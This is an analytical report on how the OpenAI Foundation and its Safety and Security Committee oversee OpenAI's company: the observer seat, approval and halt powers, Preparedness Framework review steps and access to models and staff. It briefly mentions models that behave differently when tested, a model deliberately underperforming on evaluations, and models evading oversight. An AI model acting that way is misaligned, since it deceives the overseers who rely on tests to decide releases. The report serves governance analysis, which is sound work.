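Microsoft said it no longer needed its observer seat because the new board had made good progress. Competition regulators were also examining its partnership with OpenAI, and the two companies sold rival AI products. American law forbids a person from being a director of two competitors, and investors have often used observers to avoid violating that ban. This has become riskier because, according to Gasaway and Winter, the US antitrust agencies argued in January 2025 that the same prohibitions should apply to observers.

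The foundation doesn't sell AI products, so Kolter's seat shouldn't raise this problem. Microsoft held its seat to protect its own investment and could give up the seat when it became awkward. Kolter's seat exists so that the foundation can oversee the company, and he has no power to give it up on the foundation's behalf.

### Whether the chair can tell the rest of the committee

Paragraph 10 does not mention what the chair may do with the information. The case for letting him share it with his committee is fairly strong. He has the seat because he chairs the committee, and the committee, not its chair, decides whether to halt a release. Paragraph 5 requires foundation directors to act with loyalty and care toward the foundation. A chair who knew of a serious test result and kept it from colleagues about to vote on the model would have trouble meeting that standard.

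A confidentiality agreement could limit what Kolter shares with his committee. Observers have no automatic duty of confidentiality, so companies usually ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement, often the company's standard form. The National Venture Capital Association's model provision used to require observers to handle information in a "fiduciary manner", but the association removed those words in 2020. Whether Kolter has signed anything is not publicly known. An agreement that stopped him from briefing his committee would defeat the purpose of the seat, but one might plausibly restrict copies or prevent him from sharing certain technical secrets.

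Until September 2026 the issue probably made little practical difference, because the other members of the committee, as far as is known, were all company directors who received the board's papers themselves. Paul Christiano, who joined that month, is not a company director, so he gets board papers only through his own observer seat or from Kolter.

The memorandum doesn't require the company to give Christiano an observer seat, or to let him keep it. Paragraph 14 requires only that there be a second director who serves solely on the foundation's board. His seat is instead based on the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of his appointment, OpenAI's earlier statement that the second foundation-only director would be an observer, and whatever unpublished document implements them. It is unknown whether he can attend committee meetings or see everything that Kolter sees.

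The company might also want tighter confidentiality terms for Christiano than for Kolter, because Christiano is still a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He will recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

Any further foundation-only members of the committee would have no right to board papers under paragraph 10. Critics such as Not For Private Gain worry that nearly all the foundation's directors also serve the company, and the *OpenAI Report Card* counts only two of 11 who do not. But each time the foundation replaced a dual director on the committee with an independent one, the committee would have one fewer member entitled to the company's board papers. It would then depend more heavily on Kolter's seat and on his freedom to share what he learns there.

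### Compared with an ordinary controlling shareholder

An ordinary controller has no right to send an observer to board meetings, and section 220 mostly gives it access to records of what the board has already done. Kolter can hear discussions as they happen, including those that lead to no decision and barely appear in the minutes, and he can ask for more information before the company acts.

The terms are not especially generous, since small investors in start-ups regularly negotiate for similar ones. Morrison Foerster describes contracts that give venture investors financial information and sometimes a formal observer right. Many observer contracts cover committee papers more clearly than paragraph 10 does. Unlike most of these investors, Kolter has a promise that was made to a state attorney general and has no published exceptions.

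The foundation can make anyone a director of the company except the chair of its safety committee. This leaves it worse off in one respect than an ordinary parent company, which could give its best safety expert full access to a subsidiary's files by making that person a director.

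## How safety evaluations reach the committee before a release

The Safety and Security Committee can hold up the release of a model, so OpenAI's managers have a strong reason to give it the test results it asks for. Paragraphs 9 and 11 of the California memorandum give the committee this power, but neither contains an express right to demand documents. The closest thing to such a right is a sentence in an April 2025 company policy that OpenAI has been rewriting since August 2026.

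### The approval right and the power to halt

Paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's memorandum gives the committee the authorities listed in the 2024 board consent. The consent is unpublished, and the paragraph quotes only its phrase about "overseeing and reviewing" safety and security processes and practices "with respect to model development and deployment". The company and the foundation must also sign the approval contract, which gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. This right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization".

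Paragraph 11 lets the committee require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". It might do so if it distrusts a test, for example, or worries about a danger for which OpenAI has set no threshold.

If the committee has only a power to halt a release, rather than a right to approve it, the company can go ahead without waiting for the committee to agree. The committee therefore has to find out about the release in time to intervene.

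The word "effective" makes it somewhat unclear which of these the approval contract provides. It could mean that the right must work in practice, or that the arrangement amounts to an approval right without formally being one. In the second case, the committee might only be able to object.

"Current practice" is also hard to define. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing major model releases. Its September 2024 update on safety practices was more specific. Company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. A power to delay releases doesn't necessarily mean the committee must approve each one, so the practice that the memorandum preserves may give the committee less control than the term "approval right" suggests.

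### Why a veto produces information

Suppose the company wants to launch a model next Monday and has sent the committee a two-page summary of its cybersecurity tests. The committee asks for the full logs. If managers refuse, the committee can withhold its approval, which costs the company money every day until it hands over the logs.

By contrast, when a shareholder makes a books-and-records request, the company keeps the documents while the case goes on. The committee can also ask for anything that bears on its decision, including raw transcripts or a conversation with the people who ran the tests. It can ask for a new test too, which a right to inspect records would not provide.

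There are limits to this leverage:

- The committee has to know what to ask for. A veto doesn't help if the summary leaves out the one result that would have worried it.
- It only works on decisions that need the committee's approval, and it is weakest after the committee has given it.
- The threat has to be credible. Blocking a major launch over a minor request would look disproportionate, and part-time directors may be reluctant to do it.

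The foundation's finances could also make the committee reluctant to delay a release. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the foundation's warrant, which depends on a steep rise in OpenAI's share price, could bias the committee toward speed. The mission-only rule is meant to prevent this, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a member had followed it.

### The steps before a release

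OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the main public account of how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm and "Critical" for models that create qualitatively new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

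Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them, and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders.

The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it isn't sure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study by an outside organization. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and covers how well the safeguards work, what risk remains and the limits of the evidence. The group can then recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger safeguards.

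The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership can accept the remaining risk and release the model against the group's advice. It also appoints the group's members and chair. It can decide without the group's participation, so the group can't block a release by stalling.

The committee comes last in the review process. Under Appendix B of the framework, it has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and "require reports and information from OpenAI Leadership" as necessary for the board's oversight role. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

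| Step | What it produces | What the committee receives, as far as is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Scores and model transcripts | Nothing automatically; it can ask leadership |
| Report to the Safety Advisory Group | Capabilities Report | No published rule sends it to the committee |
| Deep dives, if the group wants them | Expert or outside findings | No published rule sends them to the committee |
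| Review of safeguards | Safeguards Report and the group's recommendation | No published rule sends either to the committee |
| Leadership's decision | A decision to release or not | It can review the decision |
| Committee review | Approval, a request for more data, or a delay | A briefing from leadership for major releases, plus whatever it asks for |

In 2024, OpenAI described the briefing in the last row as its practice. The committee may well receive the full reports routinely, but no published rule requires it.

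A briefing can leave out a lot. Some models behave differently when they are being tested, and the framework lists this as a risk that needs more research. If a model scored just below the High threshold and its transcripts suggested that it was deliberately underperforming, a briefing might give only the score. The Capabilities Report should mention the transcripts, because it has to include noteworthy observations. It is probably the document the committee should most want to see routinely, since it is also likely to be much shorter than the raw results.

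The framework doesn't set a minimum period for the committee's review either. Leadership could brief the committee the day before a launch and still comply with Appendix B, although the committee could then delay the launch. The framework also has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly, which requires the chair of the Safety Advisory Group to coordinate with leadership but doesn't mention the committee.

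### How secure the right to require reports is

Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework lets the committee "require" information, which is a stronger right than any in the public text of paragraphs 9 and 11. But that right may not last, because the framework is a company policy that leadership can change after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The appendix also lets the committee require information only from leadership, not directly from the group or the staff who ran the tests.

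The text is also out of date. It refers to "the Board" as if there were only one, and doesn't specify which board can reverse a release decision. Not For Private Gain (2026) objected in September that the document reflected neither the new structure nor the committee's power to require mitigations.

If the company removed the committee's right to information from the framework, the memorandum might still protect it. The April 2025 framework was in force when the foundation signed the memorandum, so it is good evidence of "current practice prior to the Recapitalization". The committee could argue that this practice included requiring reports from leadership, so the approval contract must preserve that power. The company could reply that the phrase describes the approval right and not every power that went with it. The committee seems to have the better argument, because an approval right without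 information would be worth much less than the one it had.

The company may also need the committee's approval to replace the Preparedness Framework. Paragraph 9 covers the company's safety and security "processes and practices", and the framework is the most important written statement of them, so on a natural reading the paragraph also covers replacing it.

### What Kolter told the court

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said the committee had also delayed models "many other times" by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that there had been no pushback when it used its authority.

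Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee can use its veto to get information. The committee asked for data, and the release was delayed until it got an answer. The testimony also suggests that the committee usually asks for information informally and doesn't simply accept the first briefing. Kolter has an interest in presenting his committee as effective, but he was testifying in court and gave specific numbers, and OpenAI's staff would know if he had made them up.

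His testimony leaves a lot open, at least as published accounts report it:

- He didn't name the models or say how long the delays lasted.
- He didn't say whether the formal requests came before or after the recapitalization. The committee dates from 2024, so both could predate the approval contract.
- It isn't clear what data the committee asked for, or whether it got raw results or a better summary.
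- Without knowing how many releases the committee reviewed, it is hard to tell whether two formal delays is a lot.
- The committee can't count the occasions when it didn't know there was something to ask about.

The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked the company to give up much. "Requested" is also a little weaker than "required", though this may only be politeness between people who work together.

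The trial's outcome doesn't help settle these questions because the case was not about how well the committee reviews models. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, and Musk said he would appeal.

The committee depends on the work of OpenAI's safety staff, which Kolter estimated at about 200 people, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage of the trial. One team handles guardrails and evaluations, and another, the preparedness team, deals with the Preparedness Framework. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the newspaper was right, the committee would need to know who now prepares the reports it relies on for its review.

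### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI faces penalties under the California law if it doesn't comply with this framework.

Under the new framework, the committee directly receives only material updates to the framework itself. The company must present these to the committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and must publish the changes within 30 days of the update. Requiring the company to present an update is weaker than requiring the committee's approval, and the text leaves open whether the committee sees an update before it takes effect.

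For individual releases, the document refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for "additional detail" on how OpenAI governs deployment. This reference probably doesn't make Appendix B part of the legally binding framework, because it only tells readers where to find more information. If it did, refusing the committee a report could lead to a penalty.

The new framework also requires the company to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. This document would help the committee see which assumptions to check, but the framework doesn't require the company to send it to the committee.

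Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one, the Preparedness Framework. The criticism is fair on several matters that affect what the committee can learn. The Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators when they are available and a release warrants deeper testing. Under the new framework, OpenAI only "may" seek outside input. Without outside evaluators, the committee depends entirely on the company's own account of its models.

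But the new framework is broader in other ways. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the old definition of severe harm. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control as risk categories, although OpenAI describes much of its work on both as exploratory. The old framework still applies, and OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks when it published the new one.

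### Changes since August 2026

OpenAI soon faced a case that the old framework had not provided for. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had Critical cybersecurity capabilities. It paused some of Astra's training and evaluation. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI restarted its largest frontier training run on 28 August, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first Critical model.

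The April 2025 framework called for OpenAI to stop further development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had a model of this kind. Not For Private Gain accuses the company of improvising. OpenAI could answer that it did specify safeguards for Astra, including isolated testing environments and stronger protection of the model's weights, but had not yet written them into the framework.

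Either way, the committee had no published standard for judging those safeguards. It could still act, since paragraph 11 doesn't depend on thresholds, but it would have needed more information than usual because it could not check the company's reports against a list of requirements.

OpenAI has since released Astra, and the April 2025 text is still the latest known version of the Preparedness Framework. The tracking service ConductAtlas found only formatting changes when the newer framework's web page changed in September (*Change record*, 2026).

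In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It set out early guidelines, which OpenAI was still working to codify in a framework. If the company adopts such a rule and sends the documents to the committee, the committee would get evidence while a model is still in training, whereas the published process now gives it a clear role only near the end.

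### Models that stay inside the company

A model can be dangerous before its release. The models behind the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face were in testing at the time, so a committee that reviewed only public releases would not have been scheduled to review them.

The Preparedness Framework applies to "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. OpenAI can also choose to test a checkpoint during training if it expects a severe risk before release. A model with High cybersecurity capability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and a Critical model needs safeguards throughout its development. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI's newer framework is narrower and covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model will evade oversight.

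The memorandum covers internal models more clearly in paragraph 9 than in paragraph 11. Paragraph 9 covers "model development and deployment" and doesn't limit deployment to customers, so the committee's approval right should extend to a decision to let thousands of employees use a new agent, or to restart a training run that the company had paused over safety concerns. Paragraph 11 mentions only halting a "release". The committee could perhaps also use it to require other mitigations during training, but paragraph 9 would be a stronger basis for that.

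Kolter's testimony about delays concerned releases, and a public launch gives the committee a natural deadline for demanding evidence. Internal use may begin gradually, with a few researchers and then a few hundred, so there might be no single moment when managers think they need approval. To have the same leverage over internal models, the committee would need a defined point at which internal use requires its review. The approval contract may define that point, but the public documents don't.

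### What counts as "safety and security"

The committee can veto company actions "relating to safety and security", a phrase the public documents never define. Not For Private Gain argues that nobody outside OpenAI can therefore know what approval rights the committee has in practice, and that OpenAI could easily fix this by publishing the relevant part of the contract.

The memorandum describes safety and security matters in three ways. The mission-only rule in paragraph 8 covers issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", which seems to cover the whole business. Paragraph 9 quotes the narrower phrase about developing and deploying models, then extends the approval right to safety and security actions "as described above". If "as described above" refers to that narrower phrase, which seems the most natural reading, the approval right is narrower than the mission-only rule. The observer seat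 in paragraph 10 comes with information about the safety and security "of AI" and of AGI.

Not For Private Gain points out that the mission-only rule also covers "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members in that role. But this doesn't show what the committee is allowed to do, including how far the veto extends.

The table below compares a narrow reading, which covers only the severe risks in OpenAI's frameworks, with a broad one, which covers anything the company does that affects safety. The answers are inferences from the public wording.

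| Company decision | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Release a new frontier model | Covered | Covered |
| Use a training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor | Probably covered | Covered |
| Weaken ChatGPT's protections for teenagers | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Sign a contract with the Pentagon | Not covered, unless it changes a model's safeguards | Probably covered |
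| Lobby against an AI safety bill | Not covered | Uncertain |

Some of these examples come from real disputes. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. It also cites rumors that Astra uses a technique that makes the model cheaper and smarter but harder to monitor.

OpenAI's public descriptions leave unclear which of the company's decisions the committee governs. OpenAI says the committee governs the safety and security practices "of all of OpenAI", which establishes only that the company is included. One practical argument for a narrow reading is that a small committee of part-time directors could not review every change to ChatGPT's content rules. But the committee could delegate routine matters or choose not to review them, while keeping the right to review them.

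The text seems to support an intermediate reading. Protections for teenagers are a safety practice in deploying a model, so paragraph 9 should cover them even though they are far from the catastrophic risks in the Preparedness Framework. Lobbying is not part of developing or deploying a model, so the paragraph would cover it only on a strained reading.

The scope of the phrase affects what the committee learns as well as what it controls. If the company classifies a decision as commercial, it has no reason to bring it to the committee, which may never learn of it. Paragraph 9 of the public text also doesn't specify who settles a disagreement, whereas paragraph 13, on services and resources, gives the foundation's board the final word. The committee clearly has the power to withhold approval of the next model, and its best response would be to do so until it gets an answer about the disputed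 decision. This would be reasonable only if the decision were connected to that model.

### What an ordinary controller could veto

A controlling shareholder has no default right to approve a company's products or delay their release. It could threaten to replace the directors, but that would usually be too slow to stop a launch.

Large investors often negotiate vetoes, but these tend to concern money and ownership. According to Lopatto and Field's account of testimony from Mike Wetter, who led corporate development at Microsoft, Microsoft had an approval right over some OpenAI transactions, and all the limited partners in OpenAI's earlier structure had rights over major decisions. Such a veto would let an investor see the terms of a merger, but it would be much less useful for getting the results of a safety test for biological weapons risk.

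The foundation is therefore much better placed than an ordinary controlling shareholder to see safety evaluations before a release. It can make the company delay a release, and Kolter's testimony suggests that it has done so. But a careful parent company would usually have a contract that lists which reports it must receive and when. The public text of paragraphs 9 and 11 contains no such list, so unless the approval contract has one, the committee must decide what to ask for each time.

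## Access to models, research and employees under the services agreement

If the committee distrusts a briefing on a new model, it can demand more data or try to have the model tested independently. The foundation's best basis for running its own tests is paragraph 13 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, which provides for free access to OpenAI's models, research and employees. A books-and-records request would not get it access to a model or an interview with an employee. But the negotiators may instead have meant paragraph 13 to give a charity the technology and help it needs for its grant programs.

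### The terms of paragraph 13

Paragraph 13 describes the services agreement, which the company and the foundation had yet to sign, so the agreement's actual terms could be narrower than the promise. According to the memorandum, the foundation can call on:

- OpenAI's advanced research;
- its intellectual property;
- its products and platforms, including AI models, APIs (the interfaces through which other software uses a model) and related tools;
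- operational and programmatic support;
- the company's employees.

The list is open-ended ("including but not limited to"), so the foundation could argue that "resources" include things the list omits, such as incident logs and internal messages. The company could reply that a log is a record, and that the paragraph is about services and resources.

The services agreement mentions models only as an example of products and platforms. Unreleased models are probably still covered, even if the company argues that they aren't products yet, because they are plainly advanced research and intellectual property, which the agreement also lists.

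The arrangements for access to research and intellectual property must be "designed to preserve the value of the intellectual property". This condition affects how the foundation gets access, but doesn't seem to let the company refuse it altogether. The company could require the foundation's staff to use a model on the company's own servers, take no copies and sign confidentiality agreements. The condition doesn't mention employees, although an engineer may know as much confidential information as the files contain.

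Under the services agreement, both sides must act reasonably and with the intent of advancing the foundation's mission. The foundation can ask only for what it reasonably requires, and the company has to provide only reasonable services and resources. The foundation's board must also be reasonable when it settles a disagreement. The company can therefore object that a request is too large or badly timed, even if it accepts the request's purpose.

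The company can't charge for any of this, so it can't discourage requests by billing for engineers' time and computing power. But because it bears the whole cost, it will probably raise cost whenever the two sides discuss what is reasonable.

If they can't agree, the determination of the foundation's board "shall control", which is the strongest term in the paragraph. The board decides how much the foundation needs and, apparently, whether the mission calls for it, since the dispute is over what would "adequately support the NFP's Mission". The company might still contest a decision as unreasonable. The rule also sets no deadline, and it leaves the decision to the full board rather than the committee, though most of the board's members also sit on the company's board.

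The company can't terminate the agreement without the foundation's written consent. Unlike the foundation's power over directors and its veto, this access doesn't depend on holding Class N stock. Based on the public text, the foundation would keep its access even if it gave up control of the company.

The Delaware Department of Justice's press release lists nearly the same items in one sentence and requires only "the intent of advancing the mission". It omits the tests of reasonableness, the protection for intellectual property, and the rules on payment, disagreements and termination. On that wording alone, the foundation would have fewer limits on what it could ask for but no way to win a disagreement about it. The press release probably omits these terms only because it is a summary, since Not For Private Gain describes the parallel paragraph of the Delaware statement as also requiring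 support at no cost.

### Whether inspecting the company supports the mission

The foundation can have what it reasonably requires "to support its Mission". This could include access for inspecting the company, or it could mainly mean help with the foundation's grantmaking. For example, the foundation might want free use of a model for its grantees, or an engineer to help a hospital set one up.

The grantmaking reading has considerable support. "Programmatic support", products and APIs are what a charity needs to run programs. Paragraph 13 also doesn't mention the committee, unlike paragraphs 9 to 11. And in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the new structure would give the nonprofit "technological and financial resources to support programs" that spread the benefits of AI.

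Delaware also seems to have seen access as part of a fair deal for the nonprofit. The press release lists control of the company as one of three aims of the attorney general's review, but it puts access to technology under a different aim, fair treatment of the nonprofit "both financially and in terms of access to OpenAI's technology". This fits with the fact that the right of access isn't tied to Class N stock. Because the right would survive the loss of control, it looks more like part of an endowment than a tool of oversight.

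The wording is broader than this history, however. The Delaware press release describes the mission as including the safe development of AGI. The foundation can pursue that through grants, but also by controlling the company, which is arguably more important. Under paragraph 2, the foundation keeps "control and oversight" of the company, and the mission-only rule covers the committee's decisions. If the committee serves the mission when it votes on a dangerous model, it presumably also does so when it asks to test the model before voting.

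Not For Private Gain takes the broader view and rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 13, partly because it found no sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

The committee's chair receives the papers specified in paragraph 10 without asking, whereas paragraph 13 applies only on request and only to what is reasonable. Paragraph 10 would therefore still be useful if paragraph 13 allowed inspection, although the company could object that specifying the papers would then hardly be necessary. The two paragraphs overlap somewhat, as is common in agreements like this.

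The negotiators probably had grants mainly in mind, but the wording also covers oversight. The foundation's board makes the final decision on what the mission needs. If the board decided that the mission needed safety testing, the company could do little except argue about what was reasonable.

### An unreleased model and two engineers

Suppose the company plans to release a model in four weeks and, in its summary, rates the model just below the High threshold for cybersecurity. The committee wants its own tester to spend two weeks with the model, with help from two company engineers who know the test systems.

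The request would have to come from the foundation, because paragraph 13 gives the committee no rights of its own. Kolter could probably send it if the foundation's board had delegated that power to the committee, which the 2024 board consent may do. Otherwise he might need the full board's approval first.

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, so it would have trouble arguing that nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other things. The committee's tester could work under similar restrictions, without a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

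The staffing request is modest too. Two engineers are about 1% of the safety staff, which Kolter estimates at roughly 200 people. The company could fairly object if the committee had picked the two people finishing the model's safeguards, but then it should offer two others.

If managers still refused, the foundation's board would decide. Paragraph 13 sets no deadline, so with only four weeks before the release, a slow reply could be as bad as a refusal. The committee's best response would be to use its approval right to delay the release until the tester had finished.

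The two engineers might also be in an awkward position, because the company pays them and decides on their promotions. Paragraph 13 doesn't specify whose instructions they follow while helping the foundation, or whether they can tell the committee things their managers would rather they didn't. They would be very useful for getting the tests to run, but less useful for judging whether their colleagues had missed something. The committee would want its own tester for that.

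The table below applies the public text to other requests. The results are inferences, and the services agreement may have different terms for some of these requests.

| Request | Closest words in paragraph 13 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Free use of released models for grantees | Products and platforms | Yes, up to a reasonable volume |
| An hour with the researcher who ran a test | Employees | Probably yes, though the company could argue that "access" means help with the foundation's work |
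| A version of a model that rarely refuses requests | Advanced research; models | Probably yes, on the company's servers |
| The full log of a safety incident | Only the general word "resources" | Uncertain; the committee's power to require reports from leadership is a better basis |
| A copy of a model's weights to keep | Intellectual property | Probably no, because a theft could destroy their value |
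| Twenty engineers, permanently | Employees | Probably no, unless the foundation's board insisted and could show a need |

### Who would do the testing

The foundation would need people who can test a frontier model, and it isn't known to have assigned anyone to do that for the committee.

The OpenAI Foundation's tax return for 2024 shows net assets of about $14 million. A year later, its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion, including $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, nearly all of which seems to be the $40.5 million for community nonprofits that WTOP reported.

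These figures reveal little about its present capacity, because the foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, by Not For Private Gain's account. The senior people it is known to have hired since then mostly run grant programs or the organization itself:

| Person | Role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | Leads AI resilience | Computer scientist and OpenAI co-founder |
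| Jacob Trefethen | Head of life sciences and curing diseases | Health and science grantmaker |
| Robert Kaiden | Chief financial officer | Deloitte, Twitter and Inspirato |
| Jeff Arnold | Director of operations | Early OpenAI employee, later at Oracle and Dropbox |
| Lennart Heim | Director of AI resources | Not given in the foundation's job advertisement |

The foundation announced a search for an executive director in March 2026. Inside Philanthropy found the post still empty in the middle of the year, and Not For Private Gain found no chief executive in September. None of the ten latest announcements on the foundation's website, the newest from after 21 September, has a headline about filling the post. An executive director could make requests under the services agreement routine, but without one, a member of the part-time board has to initiate them.

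The foundation is looking for people who understand model evaluation, but for other work. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* advertises a job for someone with "deep technical fluency" in how developers evaluate and audit frontier models. The officer will find and fund outside organizations that do independent testing, develop standards or carry out safety research, and will recommend grants to the board. The advertisement lists no duty to test OpenAI's own models or to help the committee. The officer will build relationships with AI companies' safety teams, which might be useful to the committee but would fall far short of oversight.

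Another advertisement, in the OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles*, is for someone to explore and carry out purchases and rentals of computing power. This suggests that the foundation may not expect to get everything from the company. Paragraph 13 doesn't list computing power, though "resources" could cover it. The foundation seems to want computing power largely for its grant programs. It may think that supplying its grantees would be too much to ask of the company, or it may want a supply that the company doesn't control.

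Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the foundation in similar terms at the *Musk v. Altman* trial. A lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, and Taylor indicated that it did not, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He called the company "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety", and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

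Not For Private Gain argues that this ignores the commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general. The worry is fair, but the testimony is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the question was about research staff and a foundation can oversee safety without doing research. According to California Insider, Taylor also testified that the nonprofit's board still controls both organizations. Still, he could have mentioned the committee when he explained who ensures safety, and he chairs the board that would settle any disagreement under paragraph 13. If he thinks of the foundation mainly as a grantmaker, he may be less likely to think its mission requires an inspection.

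The foundation presents itself to the public in much the same way. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's home page listed three priority programs (life sciences, AI resilience and civil society) and didn't mention overseeing the company.

The committee may still have help. The company could lend it staff without announcing it, and paragraph 13 would be a natural basis for doing so. As a partial precedent, OpenAI put several of its technical leaders on the committee when it was formed in May 2024, and said it would consult outside experts. But the committee was not yet independent of management then, and borrowed staff would have the same divided loyalties as the two engineers in the example.

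Since Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026, the committee has had at least two members, Christiano and Kolter, who can read a technical report critically and identify missing tests. Christiano has also evaluated frontier models for the US government. But the OpenAI Foundation's announcement doesn't mention any staff to support him, and a part-time director can't spend two weeks running tests before each release. Even one or two full-time evaluators who answered to the committee would probably make paragraph 13 much more useful. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in a year, so it could easily afford their salaries.

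### The assessors inside the company

Outside assessors might fill part of the gap. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that test or study AI models (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

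It isn't clear whether any of the four reports to the committee. The committee can read what they publish, but those reports could have details it needs redacted, or could come out after the model is released. It should therefore ask for the full reports as soon as the company has them. Sharing them would take the company almost no effort, so the request would be hard to refuse as unreasonable.

Direct contact between the assessors and the committee would be better. If an assessor found something alarming, the committee would hear about it without having to ask or wait for managers to pass it on. The committee could also suggest what to test. The company may well have arranged this already, but if it hasn't, the foundation could ask for it under paragraph 13 as a form of operational support.

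The foundation could also choose its own testers. It already plans to fund independent testing organizations, and one of them could examine a model on the committee's behalf. Paragraph 13 doesn't specify whether the foundation can share its access with a grantee. Access would be easier to justify for a contractor who worked directly for the foundation under a confidentiality agreement. Such a tester would depend on the foundation for money, but that is less of a problem than depending on the company whose model it was testing.

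### Microsoft's access

Microsoft also has a contract that gives it access to OpenAI's technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the companies signed a new agreement at the time of the recapitalization. According to their joint October 2025 announcement, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, were to last until 2030 or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. Under the announcement's definition, research included models intended only for internal use.

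Some of the commercial terms have probably changed since the October 2025 announcement. PitchBook (2026) describes a $38 billion cap on the revenue that OpenAI shares with Microsoft. The research terms may have changed too, so the announcement may not describe Microsoft's current access.

As written, the foundation's rights look broader than Microsoft's. They include access to employees, have no published end date and cost nothing, and the foundation's board prevails in a disagreement. Microsoft's rights are more precise, because the announcement deals explicitly with internal models, while the foundation would have to argue that "advanced research" covers them. Microsoft also has many engineers who can use its access.

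Microsoft's rights are for building and selling products, and a license to use a model doesn't necessarily include the results of its safety tests. But if OpenAI could share confidential research under the agreement with Microsoft, which sells rival AI products, it would struggle to show that sharing it with the foundation would destroy the research's value.

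## What directors who sit on both boards may pass on

Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. They get the company's board papers automatically and can demand almost any other document, so they may already know much of what the foundation could request under paragraph 13. Delaware law lets them share most of it with the foundation. Critics doubt that these directors have enough reason to look for bad news.

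### Who sits on both boards

The nine directors who sit on both boards are Bret Taylor (who chairs both), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the foundation's board. Nobody is publicly known to sit only on the company's board.

Paragraph 14 of the California Attorney General's memorandum gave the foundation a year to have at least one director besides the committee's chair who served only on the foundation's board. OpenAI had said a second foundation director would "transition" to that role, which suggested someone would leave the company's board. Instead, the foundation brought in Christiano from outside on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline.

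The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement, though it calls this the bare minimum. "Current" could mean either a person already on the board in October 2025 or anyone in office at the deadline. The Delaware Department of Justice summarized its own condition as two directors who don't serve on the company's board, which fits the second reading.

At the recapitalization, seven of eight directors sat on both boards. After Vélez and Vince joined both in July 2026, nine of ten did. Adding Christiano made it nine of eleven, whereas moving an existing director would have made it eight of ten.

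### A director's right to company information

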